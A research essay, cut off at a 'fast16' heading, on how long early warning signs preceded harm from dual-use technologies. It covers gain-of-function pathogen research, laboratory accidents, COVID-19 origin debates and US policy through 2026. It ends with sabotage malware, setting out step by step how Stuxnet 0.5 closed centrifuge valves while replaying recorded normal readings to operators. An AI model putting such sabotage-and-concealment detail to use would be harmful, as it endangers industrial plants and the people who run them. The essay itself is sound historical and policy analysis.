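# How much warning early signs gave before dual-use technologies caused harm

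## Early signs, harm and how lead time is measured

A dual-use technology serves ordinary purposes but can also do serious damage. Laboratory methods that help virologists learn how a virus spreads could also help someone make it spread more easily. A program that finds security holes in a company's network is as useful to a thief as to the company, and a drone used to film weddings can also carry a grenade. Export-control law reserves the term for goods with both civilian and military uses. The broader definition used here also covers software that can do harm without any military involvement, such as programs that clone a voice or put a real person's face on a sexual image.

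Signs such as a published experiment, an odd purchase, a failed attempt or a post on a hobbyists' forum often appear before dual-use technologies cause harm. How much governments and companies should spend on looking for these signs depends partly on how long before the harm they appeared and whether anyone could have used the time. Lead time is the interval between the early sign and the harm, but researchers must choose a date for each, and their choices can change the result by decades.

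Asbestos is hardly a dual-use technology, but it shows how lead time depends on which harm is counted. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust had proved harmful where it hung in the air of a workroom. The British government decided to ban white asbestos a century later, in 1998. By then, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Deane's report gave no warning of the first injuries, which had already happened, but it came decades before the toll reached the thousands.

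### Weak signals and horizon scanning

The phrase "weak signal" comes from the study of business strategy. Igor Ansoff, a management scholar, wanted to know why events kept surprising large companies. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) observed that most of the firms surprised by the oil crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems. The lack of such systems had been the usual explanation for the shocks of the 1950s and 1960s.

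Ansoff argued that a firm that waits for information good enough to plan with will meet more and more crises unprepared, while one that accepts vague information will lack the detail for a thorough plan. He proposed that firms match their response to the strength of the signal, first watching, then taking cheap steps that keep options open, and committing more as the information becomes clearer. *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning* (Hiltunen, 2010) quotes his 1982 definition of weak signals as warnings "still too incomplete to permit an accurate estimation of their impact". He also described three filters that can stop an available signal from affecting a decision. An organisation may look in the wrong places, its people may fail to recognise something outside their experience, or powerful managers may keep the information from influencing what the organisation does.

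Later writers used "weak signal" loosely, sometimes for the sign and sometimes for the development behind it. Elina Hiltunen, a Finnish futures researcher, separated the signal, the issue and the interpretation. If an astronomer sees a speck of light, the speck is the signal, the asteroid is the issue, and the judgement that it might hit the Earth is the interpretation. Each can grow without the others. Reports can multiply while the issue does not change, which Hiltunen calls hype, and censorship can keep reports scarce while the issue grows. She also distinguishes between signals that come from the issue itself and signals that people produce by talking about it. Ten newspaper articles about one laboratory demonstration are signals of the second kind, and they add little to what the demonstration revealed.

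*Revisiting Ansoff's weak signals*, a literature review, finds that the concept still needs clarifying. Ahlqvist and Uotila (2020), in *Contextualising weak signals*, object that the theory treats a weak signal as an embryo that grows linearly into a full-blown trend, and that it neglects the position of the observer. The observer's position matters a good deal for dating signs. A customs officer may see an order for unusual parts years before any journalist does, so a date means little without some account of who could have seen the sign. Here, "weak signal" means an early, ambiguous sign that a hazard may be developing, with no assumption that it will grow.

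Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of threats and opportunities. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for the first signals of something new, from issue-centred scanning, which watches a known issue for evidence of whether it is emerging. People do much of this work by hand. In the annual scans that conservation scientists run, about 25 experts read widely for several months, and each anonymously submits two to five candidate issues. The group scores them all and keeps a shortlist perhaps twice as long as the final list. Participants each investigate about five issues, usually outside their own specialism, then meet at a workshop to discuss the shortlist, score it again and select the top 15 for publication. Other scanners use software to collect web pages, patents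 and social media posts, though people usually have to sift the results.

Governments do a lot of horizon scanning. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025 and lists interpreting early signals among the difficulties. The accuracy of such scans is a separate question from how early the signs appeared.

### Signs, harms and the time between them

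Five terms fix the dates.

- A first indicator is the earliest sign that someone at the time could have found. It is usually a weak signal.
- A hidden trace is evidence that existed at the time but that people recognised only later, such as a malicious program sitting unexamined in an archive.
- An actionable warning is a sign specific enough about method, actor or target to choose a countermeasure.
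- First harm is the first documented injury, loss or damage from the hazard.
- Harm at scale is the point at which harm becomes frequent or large, by a threshold stated for each case.

The idea of an actionable warning comes partly from research on terrorism. In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) collected 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. He concluded that most of the plots stopped by the authorities failed because police or intelligence agencies obtained precise information about a particular group's plans. Analysts who connected scattered clues played a much smaller part. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, he called intelligence actionable when it combined precise, tactical warning with decision makers willing to listen. The definition above requires precision but not willing decision makers. If it required both, an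 ignored warning could never count as actionable, and ignored warnings are worth identifying.

Two formulas follow:

Lead time = date of harm − date of sign

Usable lead time = lead time from the actionable warning − response time

Response time is the time needed to put a protection in place. A software patch may take days, while a new law may take years. A figure for usable lead time therefore applies only to a specific protection and a specific harm, and it can be negative.

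An invented case shows how widely the answers can differ. Suppose farms across a country water their crops through the same model of radio-controlled valve. In March 2010 a hobbyist mentions on a forum that his home-made remote control sometimes sets off a neighbour's sprinklers. Nobody can tell whether the remote, the valve or the neighbour is to blame. In September 2019 a researcher publishes the exact radio command and the model of valve that responds to it. The manufacturer needs 18 months to make and fit a replacement part. In March 2020 an extortionist floods a plant nursery. In 2021 an engineer finds a fault report in old files, dated March 2007, that describes the same flaw. By March 2022 attackers have hit 100 farms within twelve months, which is the threshold for harm at scale.

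| Measure | Date of sign | To first harm, March 2020 | To harm at scale, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time from hidden trace (fault report) | March 2007 | 13 years | 15 years |
| Lead time from first indicator (forum post) | March 2010 | 10 years | 12 years |
| Lead time from actionable warning (published command) | September 2019 | 6 months | 30 months |
| Usable lead time, after an 18-month response | September 2019 | −12 months | +12 months |

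The hazard had ten years of lead time before the first flood, but none of it was usable. A manufacturer that began work the day the researcher published could still have finished a year before the attacks became common.

Usable lead time starts only at the actionable warning, but earlier, vaguer signs still matter because they can lead to steps that shorten the response time. If the forum post had prompted the manufacturer to build valves that it could update remotely, the response might have taken a few weeks instead of 18 months, and six months' notice would have been plenty. This is Ansoff's low-cost early step, taken before anyone knows exactly what the threat is.

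### Where early signs come from

The cases compare seven kinds of source:

- scientific publications and demonstrations, in which researchers show that something can be done;
- expert warnings, in which someone with relevant knowledge argues that it will be misused;
- procurement, meaning orders for equipment, parts or services that point to a purpose;
- failed or small incidents, where someone tries the harmful use and does little damage;
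- leaks of tools, documents or data that their owners meant to keep secret;
- technical archives, such as collections of malware samples or server records;
- hobbyist and open-source communities, where people build and share things for their own interest.

Some early signs show that a harm is possible, and others show its first effects. Hiltunen similarly distinguishes early information from first symptoms. A demonstration can precede any misuse by years but may reveal nothing about who would attempt it. A failed attack often reveals the method and the target, but it comes late.

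Access varies just as much. Wintle and colleagues point out that internet-based scanning misses whatever nobody has posted yet, along with material behind paywalls, on internal networks or under commercial or political secrecy. It often misses procurement records and leaked tools for these reasons until they surface. When Hiltunen asked futurists where they found weak signals, they rated personal contacts highest. Later researchers can't reconstruct those contacts from documents, so a comparison of written sources will probably understate what people in the field knew from conversation.

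### Hindsight and the choice of cases

People who look for early signs after the harm has occurred already know what to look for. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made this point about the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* quotes her: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". Before the event, the same signal was mixed in with many others that pointed elsewhere.

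The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who in *Hindsight bias* acknowledges Wohlstetter's strong influence, studied the problem in experiments published in 1975. People read about historical episodes, and some of them learned how the episode had ended. Those who knew the ending tended to rate it as more likely, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it. It is unclear how reliable this result is. The FORRT replication atlas, under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants in the relevant study, and two failures, including one by Seda and colleagues in 2025. The practical problem remains even if the result does not hold, because a historian can search an archive for one flaw in one valve, while the engineers of the time had to read every fault report.

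Even research on early signs is open to hindsight bias. Hiltunen reviewed events that futurists had listed as "wild cards" (sudden surprises with large consequences) and judged that many, such as the move from typewriters to computers, were gradual changes that people could have anticipated. She may be right, but she made that judgement knowing how each change turned out.

Dahl disputes Wohlstetter's account. According to a CIA book review, *Constructing Cassandra*, he argues that the failure at Pearl Harbor came from collecting too little specific intelligence, not from losing signals in noise. He thinks the same of the attacks of 11 September 2001, saying there was general warning but no actionable warning. The disagreement affects how warnings are dated. If the decisive information had been collected but went unnoticed, there was an actionable warning that can be dated; otherwise there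 were only weak signals, however plainly they seem to point at the target now.

Choosing cases because harm followed creates a different distortion. The European Environment Agency acknowledged this in its 2001 volume, whose fourteen case studies were all false negatives, hazards that governments and others had once taken to be harmless. The editors invited industry representatives to supply cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered sound enough to print. The agency's second volume added an analysis of such false positives. Dahl made the opposite selection, studying only plots that failed, and concedes that he therefore cannot know whether informants and tips from the public were also present in attacks that succeeded.

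Studying only the cases that ended in collapse can even produce warning signs where nothing was driving the system towards collapse. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated an animal population under constant conditions and found 266 runs in which chance alone wiped it out. They checked the period before each collapse for two standard warning signs, rising variance and rising autocorrelation (each reading increasingly resembles the one before). Many of the populations that collapsed showed stronger upward trends in these measures than the survivors, although the same process had generated both. A researcher who saw only the collapses would have concluded that the signs predicted them.

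The fallacy in the title is to confuse two probabilities. The chance that a sign came first, given that harm followed, is P(sign | harm). The chance that harm will follow, given a sign, is P(harm | sign), and Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(harm | sign) = P(sign | harm) × P(harm) ÷ P(sign)

In another invented example, 10 of 1,000 new technologies go on to do serious harm. Early signs precede the harm in 9 of those 10, but similar signs also appear for one in five of the 990 harmless technologies, or 198. A study of only the 10 harmful technologies would report that signs came first 90 per cent of the time. For someone who saw such a sign at the time, the chance that the technology would go on to do serious harm would be 9 in 207, or about 4 per cent. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) applies the same distinction to honey bee colonies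 and reaches the negative result stated in its title.

Lowering the threshold for raising an alarm reduces missed events but increases false alarms. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings plot this trade-off as a curve, which requires data on systems that stayed stable as well as ones that collapsed. Histories of harmful technologies mostly leave out the technologies that caused no harm, so they can show how long before harm the signs appeared but not how likely a similar sign today is to lead to harm.

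Leaving out hazards that have not yet caused harm would also bias the sample. The slowest hazards are the most likely to be still pending, so a list of only completed cases makes lead times look shorter than they are. An open case is a hazard whose harm has not occurred or has not been established. Only the time since the early sign is known for these cases, and it becomes a minimum lead time if the harm eventually occurs. A false alarm is a warning whose predicted harm did not occur within the period the warning stated or implied.

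### The dating rules

The closest precedent for dating early signs is again the European Environment Agency, which asked its authors to identify when the first credible scientific warning came and to draw their conclusions in "the spirit of the times". It dated the first warning about CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974, but acknowledged that some would point to important clues missed earlier. The word "credible" leaves room for such disagreement. The rules below instead use two separate tests, first whether someone could have found the sign and then whether it was specific enough to act on.

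1. A sign takes the date on which somebody in a position to raise the alarm could first have found it. Each case states who that was: the public, a company, an intelligence service.
2. The original document or event sets the date. Later reports of the same thing do not count as further signs.
3. A hidden trace carries two dates, one for when it came into being and one for when people recognised it. It never serves as the first indicator.
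4. An actionable warning must have been specific at the time. Fragments that investigators pieced together only after the harm do not qualify.
5. Harm takes the date on which it happened, even if the victims found out or went public much later. An attempt that hurt nobody and damaged nothing is a sign.
6. Each case states its threshold for harm at scale. If no count exists, a single event of plainly large size can serve.
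7. A lead time is only as precise as its vaguer date. A sign from some point in 2014 and a harm in October 2016 give a range of 21 to 34 months.
8. Response time comes from how long the protection in question took, or from a close comparison. Without evidence of either kind, usable lead time stays blank.
9. If investigators still dispute whether a harm occurred or what caused it, the case stays open, however long ago the first sign appeared.

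## Gain-of-function research on pathogens

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. Much of ordinary genetics fits that description and is uncontroversial. Here the term refers only to the disputed experiments, which make a virus or bacterium spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* explains why virologists do them. If virologists know which changes make an influenza virus more dangerous, health agencies can look for those changes in wild viruses, forecast epidemics and start on vaccines sooner. The article also describes the risks that somebody could use the results to make a weapon, or that the altered pathogen could escape and start a pandemic.

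A published result is mainly evidence about the risk of misuse, because readers learn from it what is possible, while a laboratory accident is evidence about the risk of escape, even if nobody had altered the pathogen.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, introduced rules for work with recombinant DNA nearly 50 years ago, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). But this section dates the early signs from 2001, when an experiment on mice gave the general worry about altered organisms a concrete example.

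### Five publications and who noticed them

In January 2001 *New Scientist* reported that Australian researchers had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed mice with natural resistance to the disease and some vaccinated mice. They had been trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine to control mouse plagues. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox. The researchers themselves saw what their result could mean for smallpox and chose to publicise it, and the *Journal of Virology* published their paper in February.

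Concern in government grew only after someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in the autumn of 2001. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* dates the alarm over the mousepox paper to the aftermath of that attack. In 2004 the US National Research Council published a report that introduced the term "dual use dilemma", according to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015). The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) the same year.

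The second result came in July 2002, when a group at Stony Brook, New York, reported in *Science* that it had assembled infectious poliovirus from the published genetic sequence, using DNA from a commercial supplier. The US Defense Department funded the work. Politicians and other scientists objected after publication, and in February 2003 a group of journal editors agreed to consider security when reviewing papers. In October 2010, the US government published its first guidance asking suppliers to screen DNA orders.

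Officials responded faster to the third, the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. That virus had killed up to 100 million people, many of them healthy young adults, and *Integrating evolutionary aspects into dual-use discussion* describes decades of puzzlement over why it was so lethal. Before *Science* published the reconstruction in October 2005, the health department asked the NSABB to review the paper, and the board approved publication. About two weeks after the paper appeared, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) added the reconstructed virus to the list of agents that laboratories must register to hold. Officials could move that fast because the list and the board already existed. The board had been created, belatedly, in response to the mousepox and poliovirus alarms, so those vague early signs shortened the response time to a later one.

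The largest dispute began in September 2011. At a conference in Malta, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands announced that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in a mammal, as *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but did not spread readily from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. Both men worked with ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people.

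The two papers were under review at *Science* and *Nature* when US officials asked the NSABB for advice. The board had no legal power over publication. In late 2011 it recommended that the journals publish only after removing details that could help someone misuse the work, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. It lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, and the researchers ended it in January 2013. The White House issued a policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012). The NSABB then reversed its advice after seeing revised manuscripts, according to *Dual-use decision making*, and the papers appeared in May and June.

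Supporters of the H5N1 work pointed out that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in wild strains, though not together in one strain. If such a virus was close to evolving naturally, health agencies needed to know. This is a decent argument that the finding was valuable, but it does much less to answer the worry about escape, because a virus that might one day evolve naturally is still dangerous if a laboratory releases it first.

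The last of the five came from Canada, where David Evans's group at the University of Alberta synthesised horsepox, another relative of smallpox. Evans told an advisory committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) about the work in November 2016. Journalists reported it in July 2017, and *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018 after its own dual-use review. An American drug company had funded the work, hoping to make a vaccine. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* uses the episode to show what US policy missed, since the rules applied to government-funded research.

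| Result | First notice outside the research group and its funders | Publication | Next relevant US rule | Time from notice to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox | Press, January 2001 | February 2001 | Dual-use research policy, March 2012 | 11 years 2 months |
| Poliovirus | Journal readers, July 2002 | July 2002 | Guidance on screening DNA orders, October 2010 | 8 years 3 months |
| 1918 influenza | NSABB, September 2005 | October 2005 | Registration requirement, October 2005 | About 1 month |
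| H5N1 | Conference, September 2011 | May and June 2012 | Dual-use research policy, March 2012 | 6 months |
| Horsepox | WHO committee, November 2016 | January 2018 | Framework for screening DNA orders, April 2024 | 7 years 5 months |

The intervals measure how long the government took, which may be far longer than it needed. They also depend on which rule one counts. The March 2012 policy appears twice, but it was a response to H5N1 much more than to mousepox. Imperiale and Casadevall write that dual use was "largely ignored" until the H5N1 manuscripts caused a controversy.

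### Laboratory accidents

H1N1 influenza disappeared from the human population in 1957 and came back in 1977, first in northern China and then in the Soviet Union. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, yet virologists reported in 1978 that this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Somebody had most likely kept the virus in a freezer, but who let it out, and how, is still disputed. It may have escaped from a laboratory, though WHO's experts doubted this at the time. It may also have come from a trial of a live vaccine that researchers had not weakened enough, which Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall judged more probable in a 2015 review. The harm was real, but 1977 counts as an open case because its cause is unsettled. It certainly involved no modern gain-of-function experiment.

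The SARS infections have a clearer cause. After the 2003 epidemic had ended, a student in Singapore caught the virus through laboratory work in September 2003, as did a researcher in Taiwan that December. In spring 2004, an outbreak that started at a virology institute in Beijing infected nine people and killed one of them, the mother of a laboratory worker. Again, nobody had enhanced the virus. These cases showed that trained staff could carry a dangerous coronavirus out of a laboratory and infect people who had never been inside one.

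In 2014 three incidents at US federal laboratories became public within about a month. In June the CDC disclosed that dozens of its staff in Atlanta might have handled live anthrax. In July a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government laboratory near Washington, and the CDC disclosed that it had sent out a sample of mild influenza contaminated with H5N1. Nobody fell ill. On 17 October the government paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

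Most plausibly, the 2014 pause resulted from both the H5N1 papers, which drew attention to gain-of-function research, and the later accidents, which made action seem urgent. The pause came 37 months after Fouchier's talk in Malta but only four months after the anthrax incident, which suggests that the accidents mattered more. However, none of the 2014 accidents involved gain-of-function research, and the deadlier SARS infections had led to no such pause ten years earlier. In between, the H5N1 dispute had given critics a particular kind of experiment to oppose, and in July 2014 a group of scientists cited the new accidents when it called for limits on that work. Imperiale and Casadevall describe the same shift, from biosecurity (preventing misuse) to biosafety (preventing accidents). The papers alone led to the March 2012 policy, which required review but did not stop any research.

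Outsiders often learn of accidents late. Under existing rules, institutions have 30 days to report significant accidents, though they must report exposures at the higher containment levels immediately (NIH, 2026). The public can obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests. NIH took comments until 19 October 2026 on draft rules that would require institutions to report any potential laboratory-acquired infection, any release that could endanger the community and any incident at the two highest containment levels.

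### The origin of COVID-19

Whether gain-of-function research has already done enormous harm depends on where SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, came from. Countries reported more than 7 million COVID-19 deaths to WHO between December 2019 and May 2023, and WHO estimates the true toll at 20 million or more.

In WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), the fullest official review, the international scientific advisory group SAGO concluded that most of the available published evidence supports a natural origin, either directly from bats or through another animal. The Huanan market in Wuhan played a large part in early transmission, and genetic traces there came from several wild species that could have carried the virus. Related viruses live in bats in China and Laos. But the known bat viruses are too distantly related to be the direct source, no animal from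 the market tested positive, and nobody has traced the animals back to the farms or traders that supplied them. The market might only have amplified an outbreak that began elsewhere.

The case for a research-related origin is mostly circumstantial. The first known cases appeared in a city whose Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses. Some scientists were also suspicious of a feature of the virus's genome, the furin cleavage site. SAGO found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation, because similar changes also occur in nature. It could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China did not hand over staff health records, safety audits or documents on the laboratories' work. The missing records are not evidence that an accident happened.

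SAGO was divided. One member objected to considering a laboratory incident, another resigned shortly before publication, and three more asked not to be listed as authors. WHO's director-general said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table" (WHO news release, 2025). In a February 2026 *Nature* comment, whose opening appears in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of SAGO's 27 original members repeated that most peer-reviewed evidence points to animals and that certainty would require more data. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) reports that most virologists also favour a natural origin.

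Intelligence agencies lean further towards a laboratory origin for COVID-19, with varying confidence. In 2021, four parts of the US intelligence community favoured natural exposure with low confidence, and one favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA moved to a research-related origin in January 2025, with low confidence, after a new analysis of existing evidence. Germany's foreign intelligence service rated a laboratory origin 80 to 95 per cent likely in 2020 but kept its view from the public, according to DW. SAGO, the World Health Organization's advisory group on pathogen origins, asked governments for the data behind their reports and did not get it, so outside scientists cannot check these assessments.

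The US position hardened in June 2026, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) stated in *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* (2026) that a laboratory leak had caused the pandemic. It also accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute, of manipulating intelligence assessments. ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) lists emails, drafts and a May 2020 report on whether the Wuhan institute had the conditions for modifying the virus. Being able to modify a virus does not show that anyone did, and evidence of pressure on analysts would not show where the virus came from. China's government declared its own investigation finished in April 2025 and blamed imported frozen goods, for which SAGO found no new evidence.

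Whether COVID-19 had a research-related origin is unsettled, and the lead time depends on the answer. A research-related origin would not necessarily involve gain-of-function research, because a worker could have caught an unaltered virus in a cave or a laboratory. The table uses December 2019 as the date of first harm and December 2026 as the present.

| Origin of the virus | Lead time from gain-of-function results | Lead time from the first SARS laboratory infection, September 2003 |
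|---|---|---|
| Natural spread from animals | Still open: at least 25 years 11 months from mousepox, 15 years 3 months from H5N1 | Does not apply to COVID-19 |
| Research accident with an unaltered virus | Still open, with the same minimums | 16 years 3 months |
| Escape of an altered virus | 18 years 11 months from mousepox, 8 years 3 months from H5N1 | 16 years 3 months |

Dating harm at scale from March 2020, when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, would add three months to each completed figure. Usable lead time stays blank because, although the papers and the earlier infections showed in general terms what could go wrong, none identified a laboratory, a virus and a failure that someone could have corrected.

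Gain-of-function research is therefore an open case, and its quiet record so far is weak evidence of safety. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that one laboratory working for one year on a dangerous, transmissible influenza virus had a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied in 2015 that, given the precautions in his own laboratory, the figure was far below once in 33 billion years. If each laboratory-year carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of no pandemic in *n* laboratory-years is:

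P(no pandemic) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten laboratories had done this research for 15 years, or 150 laboratory-years, the chance of no resulting pandemic would still be about 86 per cent at the higher of Lipsitch and Inglesby's two risk estimates and over 98 per cent at the lower. Fifteen years without such a pandemic would therefore give little basis for choosing between their estimates and Fouchier's.

### US policy from 2017 to 2026

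The 2014 funding pause lasted until December 2017. A review framework replaced it, requiring the health department to examine proposals likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens before funding them. In May 2024 the government announced a broader policy that combined this framework with the dual-use rules and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy.

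They took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if significant harm to society could follow:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
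- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible;
- creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The mousepox research would come under the policy's second outcome, and the H5N1 research under the fourth or fifth. The seventh covers the 1918 virus, which was reconstructed nearly 21 years before the policy. Earlier policies relied on lists of agents, but under this one researchers judge the risk of whatever they work on. Research that only might lead to one of the outcomes can still receive funding if a new independent board finds that it falls outside the ban.

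NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of such work. Critics think its wording is too vague to apply. In Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, and Gronvall said it would discourage all infectious disease research. The 40 projects that NIH suspended in 2025 give the critics' complaint some weight, since about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM, the American microbiologists' society, argued that the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

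One passage of the policy gave funding agencies until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance, and another gave them until mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both the guidance and the review system are in place. Privately funded work remains largely outside the ban, and stopping it would take legislation, according to the policy. But institutions that receive federal money must report such work to their main funding agency every year.

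### Grant applications and DNA orders as earlier signs

Reviewers who first learn of an experiment from a conference talk or manuscript can only argue about who should see the results, which is why the NSABB spent the winter of 2011 discussing what to delete from the H5N1 manuscripts. A grant application gives earlier warning because it describes what researchers hope to do. The US government funded the H5N1 work, so its officials had an opportunity to question its aim before researchers presented the results at a conference in Malta.

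The new policy requires lead researchers to state in writing, before they submit a proposal, whether it meets the definitions. The independent board should normally give its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the file, and it may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers said did not meet the definitions. If the board keeps to its schedule, the response time for a single project will fall to about three months, compared with the six months the White House needed to produce a general policy after Malta.

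Grant applications don't reveal every risk either. The mousepox result was an accident, and an application for that project would have described pest control. The 2026 policy partly addresses unexpected results by requiring researchers to stop and notify their funder within 24 hours if their work turns out to meet the definition of banned research. The horsepox group had company funding and needed no federal grant. According to *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, governments now provide less than half of life science funding, so a scan of public grants would miss a lot of research.

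Funding agencies also keep unsuccessful applications confidential. In March 2018 EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research charity, asked a US defence agency to fund DEFUSE, a project on bat coronaviruses whose partners included the Wuhan institute. The agency refused, and the proposal became public only in 2021. People who favour a laboratory origin treat it as a plan for what followed. No one has shown that any laboratory carried out the disputed parts, and SAGO found that reports based on the proposal contained much speculation. DEFUSE counts as a hidden trace, with a lead time of 21 months, only if an altered virus escaped from that line of work.

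DNA orders can reveal work that no public funder sees. The poliovirus and horsepox groups both bought DNA from commercial suppliers, who could in principle have recognised the virus from the sequence. Evans described the finished horsepox virus to WHO in November 2016, so his group must have ordered the DNA at least 14 months before publication. Funding applications and DNA orders together might have given early notice of every result except the mousepox one.

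A supplier can tell from an order what material the buyer wants, but can tell little about the buyer's purpose. Established scientists produced all five results, and no one is known to have used any of them to cause harm. A supplier who flagged every similar order would mostly flag vaccine researchers, so a flag is a good reason to check who the customer is but poor evidence of an attack. Orders also give no warning of experiments on viruses that a laboratory already has.

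The April 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both sequences and customers. Executive Order 14292 required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The July 2026 policy contains no rule on DNA orders. Its ban covers purely computational design of biological agents only if a foreign entity of concern takes part, though the policy sets up a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

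## Malware that sabotages industrial equipment

People who write sabotage malware (malicious software meant to damage or mislead) want nobody to find their work, whereas virologists usually want people to read their results. Most of the early signs were therefore files that only the attackers understood. The main exception was a US government test that damaged a large generator in 2007, years before attackers first blacked out part of a power grid.

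Factories, power stations and waterworks run much of their machinery through programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that read sensors and operate valves, motors and circuit breakers. An engineer writes instructions on an ordinary PC and loads them onto the controller, and operators watch the readings on a screen. Many controllers cannot distinguish harmful instructions from safe ones, so an intruder who takes over the engineer's PC may be able to run a pump dry or spin a rotor too fast. The intruder also has to know which settings do damage and which readings would alert staff. Stuxnet, the best-known example, dealt with both problems. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes its aim as reprogramming controllers and hiding the changes from operators.

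Attackers can sabotage industrial equipment without malware. In early 2000 Vitek Boden, who had worked for the contractor that installed the sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Australia, sent false commands to pumping stations by radio. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, and a court later jailed him. The lead times in this section cover only malware that physically damages machinery and attacks that cut off electricity.

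### Stuxnet 0.5

Stuxnet, a worm that attacked the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran, left traces years before researchers discovered it in July 2010, but outsiders did not recognise them. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. On 3 November 2005 somebody registered an internet domain whose front page advertised an agency called Media Suffix, and on 15 November 2007 somebody submitted a file to a public malware-scanning service. More than five years later, in February 2013, the security company Symantec announced that the file was an earlier version of Stuxnet, which had used the domain to receive updates. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reconstructs how that version worked.

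The malware spread through project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers, so it could reach an isolated plant on a removable drive. It then read the labels that engineers had given their valves and gauges. It looked for modules numbered A21 to A28, which fit the names publicly reported at Natanz, and for cascades (linked groups) of up to 164 centrifuges. If the plant matched, the attack ran in a cycle:

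1. The malware waited, for about 30 days, until enrichment was running steadily.
2. It recorded 21 snapshots of normal readings, one second apart.
3. It replayed those readings to the operators while it closed valves on most of the centrifuges in six of the 18 cascades.
4. Uranium gas kept flowing in. The attackers expected the pressure to reach five times its normal level, at which the gas could turn solid.
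5. After about two hours at most, it opened most of the auxiliary valves, blocked any change of settings for about seven minutes and started again.

McDonald and colleagues could not establish whether Stuxnet 0.5's valve attack damaged any equipment. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) says that an attack on a third of the cascades could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. Later versions, the first compiled on 22 June 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuges instead, which suggests that the attackers were disappointed with the valve attack. Those versions did destroy centrifuges, so the first well-established damage occurred between June 2009 and the malware's discovery in July 2010.

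### fast16

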